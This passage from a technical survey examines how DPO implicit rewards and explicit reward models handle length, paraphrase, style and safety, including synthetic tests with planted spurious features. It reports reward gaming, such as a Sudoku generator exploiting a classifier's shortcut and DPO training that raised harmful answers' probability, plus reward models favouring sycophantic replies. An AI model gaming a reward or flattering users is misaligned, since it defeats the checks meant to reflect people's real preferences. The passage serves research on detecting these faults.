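| Please | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| call | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| locksmith | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.91, so with β = 0.1 the reward is 0.19. The DPO loss contains only the total for each response, so the large term for "call" is weak evidence that this word made the response preferable. Some researchers still treat each term as a reward for its token, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes.

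The calculation needs the right starting model, which can be hard to identify. *RewardBench* (2024) notes that some developers don't document it, and that using a similar but different model reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing. If the starting model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the starting model's probability to 1, which leaves only the trained model's own probability. That score is higher for short, predictable responses, whether or not training made them more likely. On RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues found that a DPO model trained on HH-RLHF scored 62.1% with its starting model and 54.4% without it.

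### Why length is a special problem

An implicit reward adds a term for every token, so small shifts in token probability accumulate over a long response. An explicit reward model may learn to prefer long responses, but its formula doesn't make the score grow with length. Suppose the locksmith response continues with 20 tokens of filler, each 10% more probable under the trained model than under the starting model. The filler adds 1.91 to the sum and doubles the reward. If each token were 10% less probable instead, the filler would subtract 2.11 and make the reward slightly negative.

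*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a version of DPO that divides the sum by the number of tokens. According to the report, this removes the length bias. Dividing stops the score from growing just because a response has more tokens, but length can still affect it. In the example with favourable filler, the average falls from 0.38 to 0.15 per token, so the padded response now scores below the short one. A developer may want this for filler, but a necessary safety warning made of equally predictable words would also lower the average.

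Chen and colleagues found a strong length bias in practice. They sampled several responses to each prompt from a DPO model and kept the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The highest-scoring responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-scoring ones, although the preferred and rejected responses in the original training data had nearly the same length. Some of the longer responses may have been better, and comparing only the extremes exaggerates the typical difference. Still, checking lengths in the training data would not have revealed the bias. When the researchers subtracted a per-character penalty tuned to balance the lengths, the highest-scoring responses were on average 21 characters shorter than the lowest-scoring ones.

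### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) were among the first to compare the two kinds of reward systematically. They trained both kinds from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback (a dataset of GPT-4's preferences). They tested each reward on the dataset it was trained on and on five others.

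On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither explicit nor implicit rewards had a clear advantage, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit rewards were 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst. After two further rounds of DPO, a small model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

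For safety, the choice of training data mattered much more than the kind of reward. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench for rewards trained from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 33.3% | 37.7% |

Both kinds of reward did worse than chance after training on Chatbot Arena votes, which fits Movva and colleagues' finding that those voters preferred unsafe answers. So examining the comparisons can give a useful warning about either kind. But the two kinds don't perform similarly on every task. After training on HH-RLHF, the explicit reward got 89.3% of easy chat pairs right and the implicit reward only 65.6%.

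Liu, Yao and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They compared DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same data, and the implicit rewards were more accurate on RM-Bench for all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. They suggest that the starting model's probabilities help. Another possibility is that RM-Bench suits implicit rewards, because many of its wrong answers differ from the right ones in a few crucial words.

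Results from a newer benchmark can't settle the disagreement. On the safety questions of *RMGAP* (2026), which tests rewards on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a Tulu 3 model scored 55.0 and a recent Skywork reward model built on the same Llama model scored 71.5. Their developers used different training data, so the gap may not be due to the kind of reward.

### Six language models trained both ways

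Razin and colleagues investigated which changes in the data cause problems. They took six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each as an explicit and an implicit reward model on the same 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with three random seeds. Both kinds fitted the training data almost perfectly.

The test for the effect of wording used 200 held-out pairs that GPT-4.1 paraphrased, with as little overlap with the original words as possible, and translated into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that had changed the meaning. The test for the effect of subject matter used maths and code problems.

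| Test after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The implicit rewards did worse on every chat test but as well or better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a response, which makes them fragile when the wording changes but not when the subject does.

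The table supports only part of this conclusion. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for explicit rewards and 6.7 for implicit rewards, so it hardly widened the gap that already existed on the original responses. Translation narrowed the gap. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses are already worded differently from the training responses, since they are similar in meaning but use different tokens. This is plausible, though Lin and colleagues found no such gap on held-out data. They trained on far more comparisons, which may have covered more wordings.

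A second experiment gives stronger support. After training on 1,000 maths comparisons from RewardMATH, both kinds of reward were about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH pairs. Razin and colleagues treat RewardBench's maths pairs as the same subject in different wording. On those pairs, the explicit rewards scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. The two datasets may differ in more than wording, but the implicit rewards had not learned to recognise correct maths in general.

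In a controlled test, researchers trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked every original pair correctly. When the responses were paraphrased, as in "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

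A reward that had learned nothing about the new words would score about 50%, so something must have pushed the implicit rewards towards the wrong answer. The opening words may be partly responsible. Some rejected training responses started with "My", and so did the agreeing paraphrases, while the disagreeing ones started with "I". If training made "My" a less probable opening, it would have lowered the scores of the agreeing paraphrases. The implicit rewards would still be relying on tokens, but the 2% would then reflect this particular set of phrases as well as a general weakness.

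### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues explain the difference through learning dynamics, meaning how one training step on one pair changes the rewards of other responses. They simplify the problem by holding the network's internal activations h fixed. For an explicit reward, a step on the pair (y⁺, y⁻) then changes the reward of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ in proportion to

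h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

The words of ȳ affect its reward only through the network's activations. If the network represents "certainly" and "yes" similarly, a training step that raises the reward of "yes" over "no" also raises the reward of "certainly".

An implicit reward depends on the model's output layer, which has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. A training step that favours "yes" over "no" changes the weights for those two tokens but not those for "certainly" or "nope". The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" may change, but by the same factor, so the difference between their rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed activations, an implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts.

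Probabilities must also add up to one, so raising the probability of one wording lowers the total probability of the others. Suppose the starting model answers "yes" with probability 0.4 and "sure" with probability 0.3. If training raises "yes" to 0.7 and the other answers shrink in proportion, "sure" falls to 0.15. With β = 0.1, the reward of "yes" is 0.06 and that of "sure" is −0.07, although they mean the same thing. In longer responses, the effect of one token on another depends on how similar their contexts are and on a coefficient that is positive if the tokens are identical and can be negative if they differ. The coefficient is most likely to be negative when each token would have been probable in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

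Real training changes the activations too, which could let the model carry a preference from one wording to another. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, so the poor results on paraphrases show that the preference doesn't always carry over.

### Whether generating is harder than judging

A rival explanation is that DPO gives the model a harder task. An explicit reward model only has to recognise a good response, whereas a DPO model also has to write one. If writing a correct proof is harder than checking it, the implicit reward might be less accurate because the model never learned to write proofs.

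Razin and colleagues show mathematically that a model's implicit reward can rank correct responses above incorrect ones even if the model rarely generates correct ones. The reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Correct responses can outscore all incorrect ones by a margin δ even if the total probability of a correct response has grown by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4. If a model originally wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, its implicit reward could then rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the model still wrote a correct answer less than once in 100 million attempts.

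They also tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard for large networks. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward 98.0%. The DPO model could not generate a valid route for any network, including those it had trained on.

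This refutes the claim that an implicit reward needs the ability to generate correct answers, but it doesn't rule out that difficulty in generating contributes to errors on natural tasks. Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards do worse because they use activations from the middle of a response, or because they subtract the starting model's log-probability. The gap remained when they trained explicit rewards on the activations at every token, and when they trained implicit rewards without the subtraction.

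### When a model's outputs and its scores disagree

A response's implicit reward depends on how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model. This lets a model judge well without generating well, and it can also make a training report misleading. Suppose DPO raises the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand. With β = 0.1, the refusal's implicit reward is 0.69, which looks like a clear success, but the model still almost never refuses.

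*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes such a failure. The developers tried three times to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests, without success. In one attempt, training accuracy reached nearly 100%, but the model's freely generated responses did not change. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO rarely changes which of two responses a model is more likely to write.

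Training can also make behaviour worse. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, and the gap can grow while both become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They trace this to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely prevented it.

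In a hypothetical case, a model has three possible replies to a dangerous request, and DPO trains it to prefer refusal A to refusal B.

| Reply | Before | After | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Harmful answer | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

A outscores B, so accuracy on the training pair is perfect. The harmful answer has the highest reward, but a tester would discover this only by scoring it. Here the implicit reward correctly describes the change in behaviour, and the mistake is testing it only on the kind of pair used in training.

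### Testing an implicit reward for a named attribute

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that explicit reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "love". To trace the difference, they treated the log-ratio between a Llama and a Gemma model as an implicit reward and used it to score every token in the shared vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

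The raw log-ratio worked badly because it could give high scores to words that neither model would produce. A nonsense token that goes from a probability of one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, while a real answer that goes from 0.01 to 0.20 has a log-ratio of only 3.0. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The real answer then scores 0.31 and the nonsense token almost zero. On this measure, the word that most distinguished Llama was "Freedom", and for Gemma it was "Love".

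The researchers checked the measure on a version of Gemma that they had trained to answer such questions with ten words related to authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure recovered the planted words more reliably than the raw log-ratio did. The check was fairly easy, because the model answered every test question with one of those words. The researchers also planted the preference by training on example answers, not comparisons, and tested only single tokens. The method is therefore promising for finding out which values a model's training has strengthened, but there is little evidence yet on whether it would work for harmlessness in full responses.

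The study also points to a limitation of DPO's implicit reward, which measures only the change from the starting model. If a model favours communion equally before and after DPO, the two probabilities cancel and the reward shows no preference, even though the model's answers still would.

### Adapting each kind of test

Testers can use held-out labels on implicit rewards, but the test responses need fresh wording. If the test set repeats refusal phrases from the training data, an implicit reward that has learned only those phrases could score high for harmlessness. Testers can paraphrase every response and report accuracy on both the original and paraphrased versions, as Razin and colleagues did.

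Edited pairs need more care, because a rewrite changes the tokens as well as the attribute. Suppose three harmless wordings of a reply have implicit rewards of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and three harmful wordings have 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35. The averages differ by only 0.05, but a tester who compared one wording of each could get a difference anywhere from −0.25 to 0.35. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite wouldn't remove this noise, since the two texts it compares still use different words. Testers can instead write several paraphrases of each version, average their scores, and check that the attribute's effect is large compared with the variation among paraphrases. Keeping the versions equal in length also matters more than it does for explicit rewards.

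Methods that examine the network's internals carry over least directly. An implicit reward combines the probabilities of every token under two networks, so it has no single final-layer direction like u in an explicit reward.

An implicit reward is easier to test by outcome than an explicit one. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a DPO model is the best solution to the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so a tester can sample its responses and judge them without further optimisation. A developer who then uses the reward to choose between responses or label new data is optimising against it again. Chen and colleagues' 1,031-character difference appeared at that stage, so the responses the reward selects need a separate test.

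## Whether sensitivity to length or style is a fault

A reward that rises with length may be tracking detail that people want, padding or both. Chen and colleagues treated their implicit reward's preference for longer responses as a bias and subtracted a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of training against written rubrics, in which criteria met by including something had 90.2% of the weight. Responses that met more of those criteria tended to be longer.

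### Three standards

Suppose a user asks how to remove a stripped screw. A short answer gives one method in 40 words, a padded answer takes 120 words to give the same method, and a full answer gives three methods in 120 words. A reward that gives one point per method scores them 1, 1 and 3. Whether this reward has a length bias depends on which of three standards a researcher applies.

*Full neutrality* requires that the average reward not vary with length. The example fails this requirement because the 120-word answers average 2 points and the 40-word answer gets 1. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies a similar standard, measuring bias by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, regardless of the response's topic.

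*Fixed-content neutrality* requires the reward to stay the same when length changes but content doesn't. The example passes because the short and padded answers tie. Fein and colleagues adopt a version of this standard for their maths problems. They hold that verbosity alone should not give an incorrect answer a higher reward than a correct one, but they don't require the reward to ignore length everywhere.

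*Human agreement* requires the reward to weigh length as people do. If two thirds of people prefer the short answer to the padded one, the Bradley–Terry formula requires the short answer's reward to be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The example fails again, this time because it doesn't penalise padding. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for agreement using votes from Chatbot Arena. It includes only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right, so this test can't detect a reward that penalises length too heavily.

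### Early findings on length

Much of the concern about length goes back to Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three helpfulness datasets: WebGPT (answers to open questions, compared by people), technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and synthetic dialogues. They repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. A panel of annotators simulated with OpenAI models compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's.

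| | WebGPT | Technical questions | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before and after training on the learned reward (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The second row comes from comparing the rewards of responses in the same 20-token length band before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from moving to longer responses.

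The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones, which suggests that the learned rewards taught the models little that the judges valued beyond length. But on WebGPT and the dialogues, picking the longest of eight samples (the last row) produced longer responses than length-only training did and won much less often, so the judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. They accept that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for".

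The learned rewards still relied on length more than was necessary to predict people's choices. Always choosing the longer response matched the labels on only 56% to 63% of comparisons, but the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt was 0.55 to 0.72. Adding training pairs in which the losing response answered a different question lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

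### Comparing rewards with people on edited pairs

Natural comparisons can't show whether people like length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (ICLR 2026) tests more directly whether people agree with reward models, by comparing their preferences on the same edited pairs. It covers length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The researchers made the pairs with Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method, using GPT-4o to exaggerate the feature in one version. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness needed technical knowledge, so the researchers served as the three judges for those pairs.

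The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data. The table shows how often they and the human majority chose the exaggerated version.

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often |
| Sycophancy | somewhat less often than people | about 50% |

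The two standards conflict on structure and jargon. The reward models' strong preference for structure violates fixed-content neutrality but matches people's choices. The models had almost no overall preference about jargon, which roughly satisfies fixed-content neutrality, but people clearly disliked it. Fixed-content neutrality hardly applies to vagueness, since replacing specific claims with general ones changes the content.

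The edits that lengthened answers mostly added padding, as in Reber and colleagues' experiments. People could dislike these padded versions and still prefer long answers that have more content, which fits Reber and colleagues' finding that ordinary comparisons exaggerate length bias.

Matching people's overall rate is also easier than matching their choices. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of those pairs. If people choose the sycophantic version half the time, choosing at random would match their rate but differ from their choices on about 50% of pairs. Disagreement was 12.6% for structure and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

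Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human judgements. The researchers' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Over the whole set, the majority clearly tended to prefer the shorter versions, but its choice on any one pair is unreliable, so even an ideal reward would often disagree with it.

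### Where the preferences came from and what retraining changed

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training comparisons and found modest imbalances. Annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that training can amplify small imbalances. This is plausible for structure and jargon, but the evidence for the cause is indirect because they didn't train reward models on data without the imbalances.

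They then retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 edited examples per feature, plus some ordinary comparisons for structure and jargon. For each edited example, GPT-4o exaggerated the feature in a rejected response, which was still labelled as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

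The improvement came mainly from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy, also within the margin of error. A rise for structure would be expected, because people liked the structured versions about as much as the reward models did, and the new examples taught the models to like them less. The training data always penalised the feature, while the test measured agreement with people, and those aims coincide only for features that people dislike.

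### What later corrections assume

Any correction for length contains an assumption about what length is worth. The curve method that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested comes from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. It treats the reward as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + b(length of y)

It also assumes that differences in true quality average zero whatever the lengths of the two responses. If so, the average reward at each length reveals the bonus, and subtracting that average leaves the true quality. If quality rises with length, the subtraction removes that rise too. For example, if typical 40-word answers deserve 1 point and typical 120-word answers deserve 3, both get 0 after the correction.

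On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points and lowered it by about 1 point at worst. Assuming that length adds nothing to quality was therefore usually closer to the truth on that benchmark than the original rewards' treatment of length. Huang and colleagues offer a constant that controls how much of the curve to subtract when the assumption fails, but setting it well requires a separate estimate of how much quality rises with length.

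Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, aim instead for neutrality to length when content is fixed. They make length-divergent pairs, with the same content at different lengths, and content-divergent pairs, with different content at similar lengths. Their method assumes that an editor can change length and content independently, and that any preference between responses of equal length reflects content.

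They started from about 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was longer. If changing only the length reversed a reward model's choice in more than half of the edited versions, they counted the original choice as length bias. This happened in 47% of comparisons, and for these they trained the reward to prefer the originally losing response over a version of the winner edited to the loser's length. In the screw example, however, cutting the full answer to 40 words would probably drop a method. A reward that then changed its choice would be responding to the lost content, but the procedure would record length bias unless the filter for changes in meaning caught the loss.

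After this training, a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Random choices would score about 50% on both, so these figures show that the model no longer preferred longer responses, but not that it had begun to score responses by their content. The results of optimisation are more encouraging. A language model trained on the new reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained on the old reward, and its responses were about half as long.

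In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model names in advance the attributes that should count, such as factuality and relevance. The method treats everything else as spurious, including length and formatting, so nobody has to list the spurious attributes. In some training pairs, one answer is a version of the other with one named attribute improved or worsened. For other pairs, the method attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them as tied, on the grounds that neither is relevant and any remaining preference must be spurious. For a 9-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions rose from 69.3% to 84.1%.

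How the reward should treat length depends largely on the list of attributes. If the list includes completeness, a longer answer can score higher by covering more. The tie labels also suit relevance better than harmlessness. Instructions for making a bomb are still dangerous when paired with a question about gardening, so a harmlessness reward should not score them the same as a harmless reply.

### Overcorrection

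A correction goes too far when it removes sensitivity that the reward should have. Fein and colleagues' finding that four newer reward models favoured short maths solutions may be an example. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the problem on WebGPT by splitting the comparisons into those where people chose the shorter answer and all others. They tested two common corrections. One balances the training data by length. The other trains separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output.

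| Reward model | Correlation with length | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Errors on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% | 59.1% |
| Length output discarded | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% | 63.2% |

Both common corrections more than doubled the errors on comparisons where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call those comparisons "length-sensitive", but they classified comparisons only by whether the longer answer won. A long answer that won because it was accurate would be in the same group as one that won because the question needed detail.

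The fall in overall accuracy is also ambiguous. With both groups counted equally, accuracy was 58.2% without correction, 59.2% with balanced data and 57.9% with the length output discarded, so the corrected rewards were about as good at telling the answers apart. Their overall accuracy fell because people chose the longer answer more often, and the corrected rewards could no longer use length to predict that choice. This is a loss if the standard is human agreement, but it may be an improvement under fixed-content neutrality, since a prediction based on length is not a judgement of content.

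Bu and colleagues' own solution lets the value of length depend on the question:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y)

The network learns to set the weight w from the prompt. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old might get a high weight, while a question about what makes garlic spicy might get a low one. In comparisons after reinforcement learning, GPT-4o preferred the adaptive reward's responses 37% of the time and the uncorrected reward's 28% of the time. With balanced data, the corrected reward's responses won 25% of the time and lost 45%. On two other base models, though, the adaptive reward was slightly less accurate than the uncorrected one. The adaptive reward also learns w from people's choices, so if people like padding on some kinds of question, it will reward padding there.

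Lamparth and colleagues argue that poor results after a correction may occur because the pressure has moved to another feature, not necessarily because the correction was too strong.

### Refusal, brevity and politeness in a harmlessness reward

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and reinforcement learning against it did not make responses longer. They did not find this surprising, because a short reply that declines to answer is often harmless.

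Requiring a harmlessness reward to be uncorrelated with length seems too strict, since responses are often shorter because they withhold dangerous content. Vague advice on burglary, for example, is shorter and less harmful than precise advice because it leaves out steps. But cutting only the filler from precise instructions makes them no safer, so the reward shouldn't rise.

Withholding dangerous instructions and apologizing for it are two parts of a refusal that need separate treatment. Withholding the instructions is usually what makes the reply harmless, so a reward that ignored it would be useless. The apology and the stock phrase "I can't help with that" only correlate with harmlessness, because a reply that gives the instructions after an apology is as dangerous as one that gives them without it.

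A polite tone is merely correlated with harmlessness if harm means only helping someone hurt others, but it is part of what the dataset was meant to teach if harm also includes insults. Anthropic's comparisons include both kinds of harm.

Agreement with human choices is a poor standard for harmlessness unless the people were judging harm. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters strongly preferred unsafe answers to refusals. A reward that weighed refusal as those voters did would model their preferences well but would be dangerous to use as a measure of harmlessness. Agreement is also a poor standard for truthfulness when people choose sycophantic answers half the time.

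### Questions of fact and questions of purpose

Experiments can settle some of these disputes, but others need a decision about what the dataset was for.

| Feature | What experiments can show | What developers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether padding alone changes the reward, and whether people prefer padded answers | Whether completeness is part of the intended attribute |
| Refusal | Whether an apology changes the reward when the advice stays the same | Whether refusing a safe request is a failure of harmlessness or only of helpfulness |
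| Politeness | Whether rudeness changes the reward when the advice stays the same | Whether insults count as harm |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that reward models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time. Whether this is a fault depends on what the dataset was meant to teach. If it was meant to teach what people like, the models learned it well, but if it was meant to teach factual accuracy, lists should not have affected their choices. Two researchers who accept every figure in the paper could still disagree about this, and resolving it would take a written definition of the attribute rather than more data.

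HH-RLHF came with no definition of harm, so anyone who audits a reward trained on it has to supply one. An auditor who counts insults as harm and one who doesn't could run the same test on the same reward and reach opposite conclusions about whether its sensitivity to tone is a fault.

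## How the tests perform when the right answer is known

When a benchmark and a set of edited pairs give conflicting results for an ordinary reward, nobody can tell which is right because nobody knows what the reward depends on. Researchers can get around this by adding a correlate to the training data, a feature that goes with the preferred responses but has nothing to do with quality, and checking which tests detect it. Reber and colleagues did something similar when they validated RATE on altered datasets, although the true effects there were either zero or unknown.

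### Sudoku rewards with near-perfect accuracy

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022), an early example, treated Sudoku as a writing task. A small model received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to write the rest. A program can check whether the finished grid is valid, but the researchers instead trained a classifier on valid and invalid grids and rewarded the model according to how likely the classifier judged its grid to be valid. The classifier learned from labels rather than comparisons, but it could pick up correlates of validity in the same way a preference model can.

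In one version, the classifier's data contained 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. The data was flawed because 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in the bottom row. Chance alone would produce about this rate, since nine random digits are all different only once in about 1,070 tries. A classifier could therefore check only the bottom row and be right about every valid grid and 99.9% of the invalid ones.

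The trained classifier was 99.9% accurate on held-out grids. Those grids came from the same source as the training data, and the bottom-row shortcut and a proper check would give different results on only about one in 2,000 of them. Reinforcement learning then made such grids common. The table shows what the generator produced in its first 1,500 training steps, with the average reward in brackets.

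| Bottom row | Valid grids | Invalid grids |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a number | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |
| No repeats | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |

Of the grids without repeats in the bottom row, 92.8% were invalid, yet they scored almost as high as the valid ones. The table also shows that grids with a repeat in that row got an average reward of 0.67, although the classifier must have rejected nearly all such grids in the held-out test. The bottom-row shortcut doesn't explain this fault. It probably arose because the generator's grids began with dozens of correct cells, so they looked much more like valid grids than random ones did.

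Sudoku's rules forbid repeats in the bottom row, so this classifier had learned part of the intended attribute. Two other versions had flaws planted in the final digit, which does not affect validity.

| Planted flaw | Held-out accuracy | Targeted check | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids labelled valid, out of a million; these were the only grids ending in 7 | 99.3% | Accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 | About 85% of outputs ended in 7; under 15% were valid |
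| All training grids ended in 1 | 96.5% | Accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in another digit, but only 1 of 1,000 ending in 1 | Under 10% of outputs were valid |

Held-out accuracy didn't reveal any of the three faults. A probe for validity fitted on the same grids would probably not have revealed the bottom-row shortcut either, because the bottom row was enough to predict the label. Edited pairs would easily have exposed that shortcut, since swapping two numbers near the top of a valid grid makes it invalid but doesn't change a reward that depends only on the bottom row. The same edit would have revealed the fault with the 7s only if some of the edited grids ended in 7, and no valid grid in the training data did. Rechecking the labels by final digit would have revealed that fault at once. Optimisation exposed all three faults, but only because a program could check the results.

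Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern in rewards learned from comparisons. Optimising a reward that had picked up the wrong features moved behaviour away from the training data and into regions where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

### Hotels with seven irrelevant details

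In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues returned to their hotel task with a more precise design. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 comparisons between hotel profiles. Each hotel's true value came from a formula:

value = max(0, 10 − miles) + max(0, 10 − price/50) + (5 if it has at least 3 stars, otherwise −10) + noise

A hotel 5.7 miles from the convention centre that costs $101 and has 4.5 stars is worth 17.3 before noise. One that is 9 miles away, costs $452 and has 2.5 stars is worth −8.0. Seven other fields have no effect on value: street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. The researchers set all seven to match the hotel's value for 85% of the training hotels, so that better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies, and set them at random for the rest.

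They then built three test sets from the same 2,000 pairs of hotels. Prices, distances, star ratings and correct answers were identical in all three, and only the seven irrelevant fields differed.

| Accuracy | Fields match value | Fields random | Fields reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, ordinary training | 97.8% | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training (one run) | 96.1% | 60.9% | 12.7% |
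| Llama 1B, with 2,000 added ties | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.3% |

The seven fields must have caused the 67-point fall in the first row, because nothing else changed. Natural benchmarks don't allow this certainty. The larger model relied on the irrelevant fields even more.

The ties in the last row are extra training pairs of equally good hotels that differ only in the seven fields, with the winner chosen by coin flip. Adding them nearly eliminated the fault, so the small model could evidently learn the right rule from the text.

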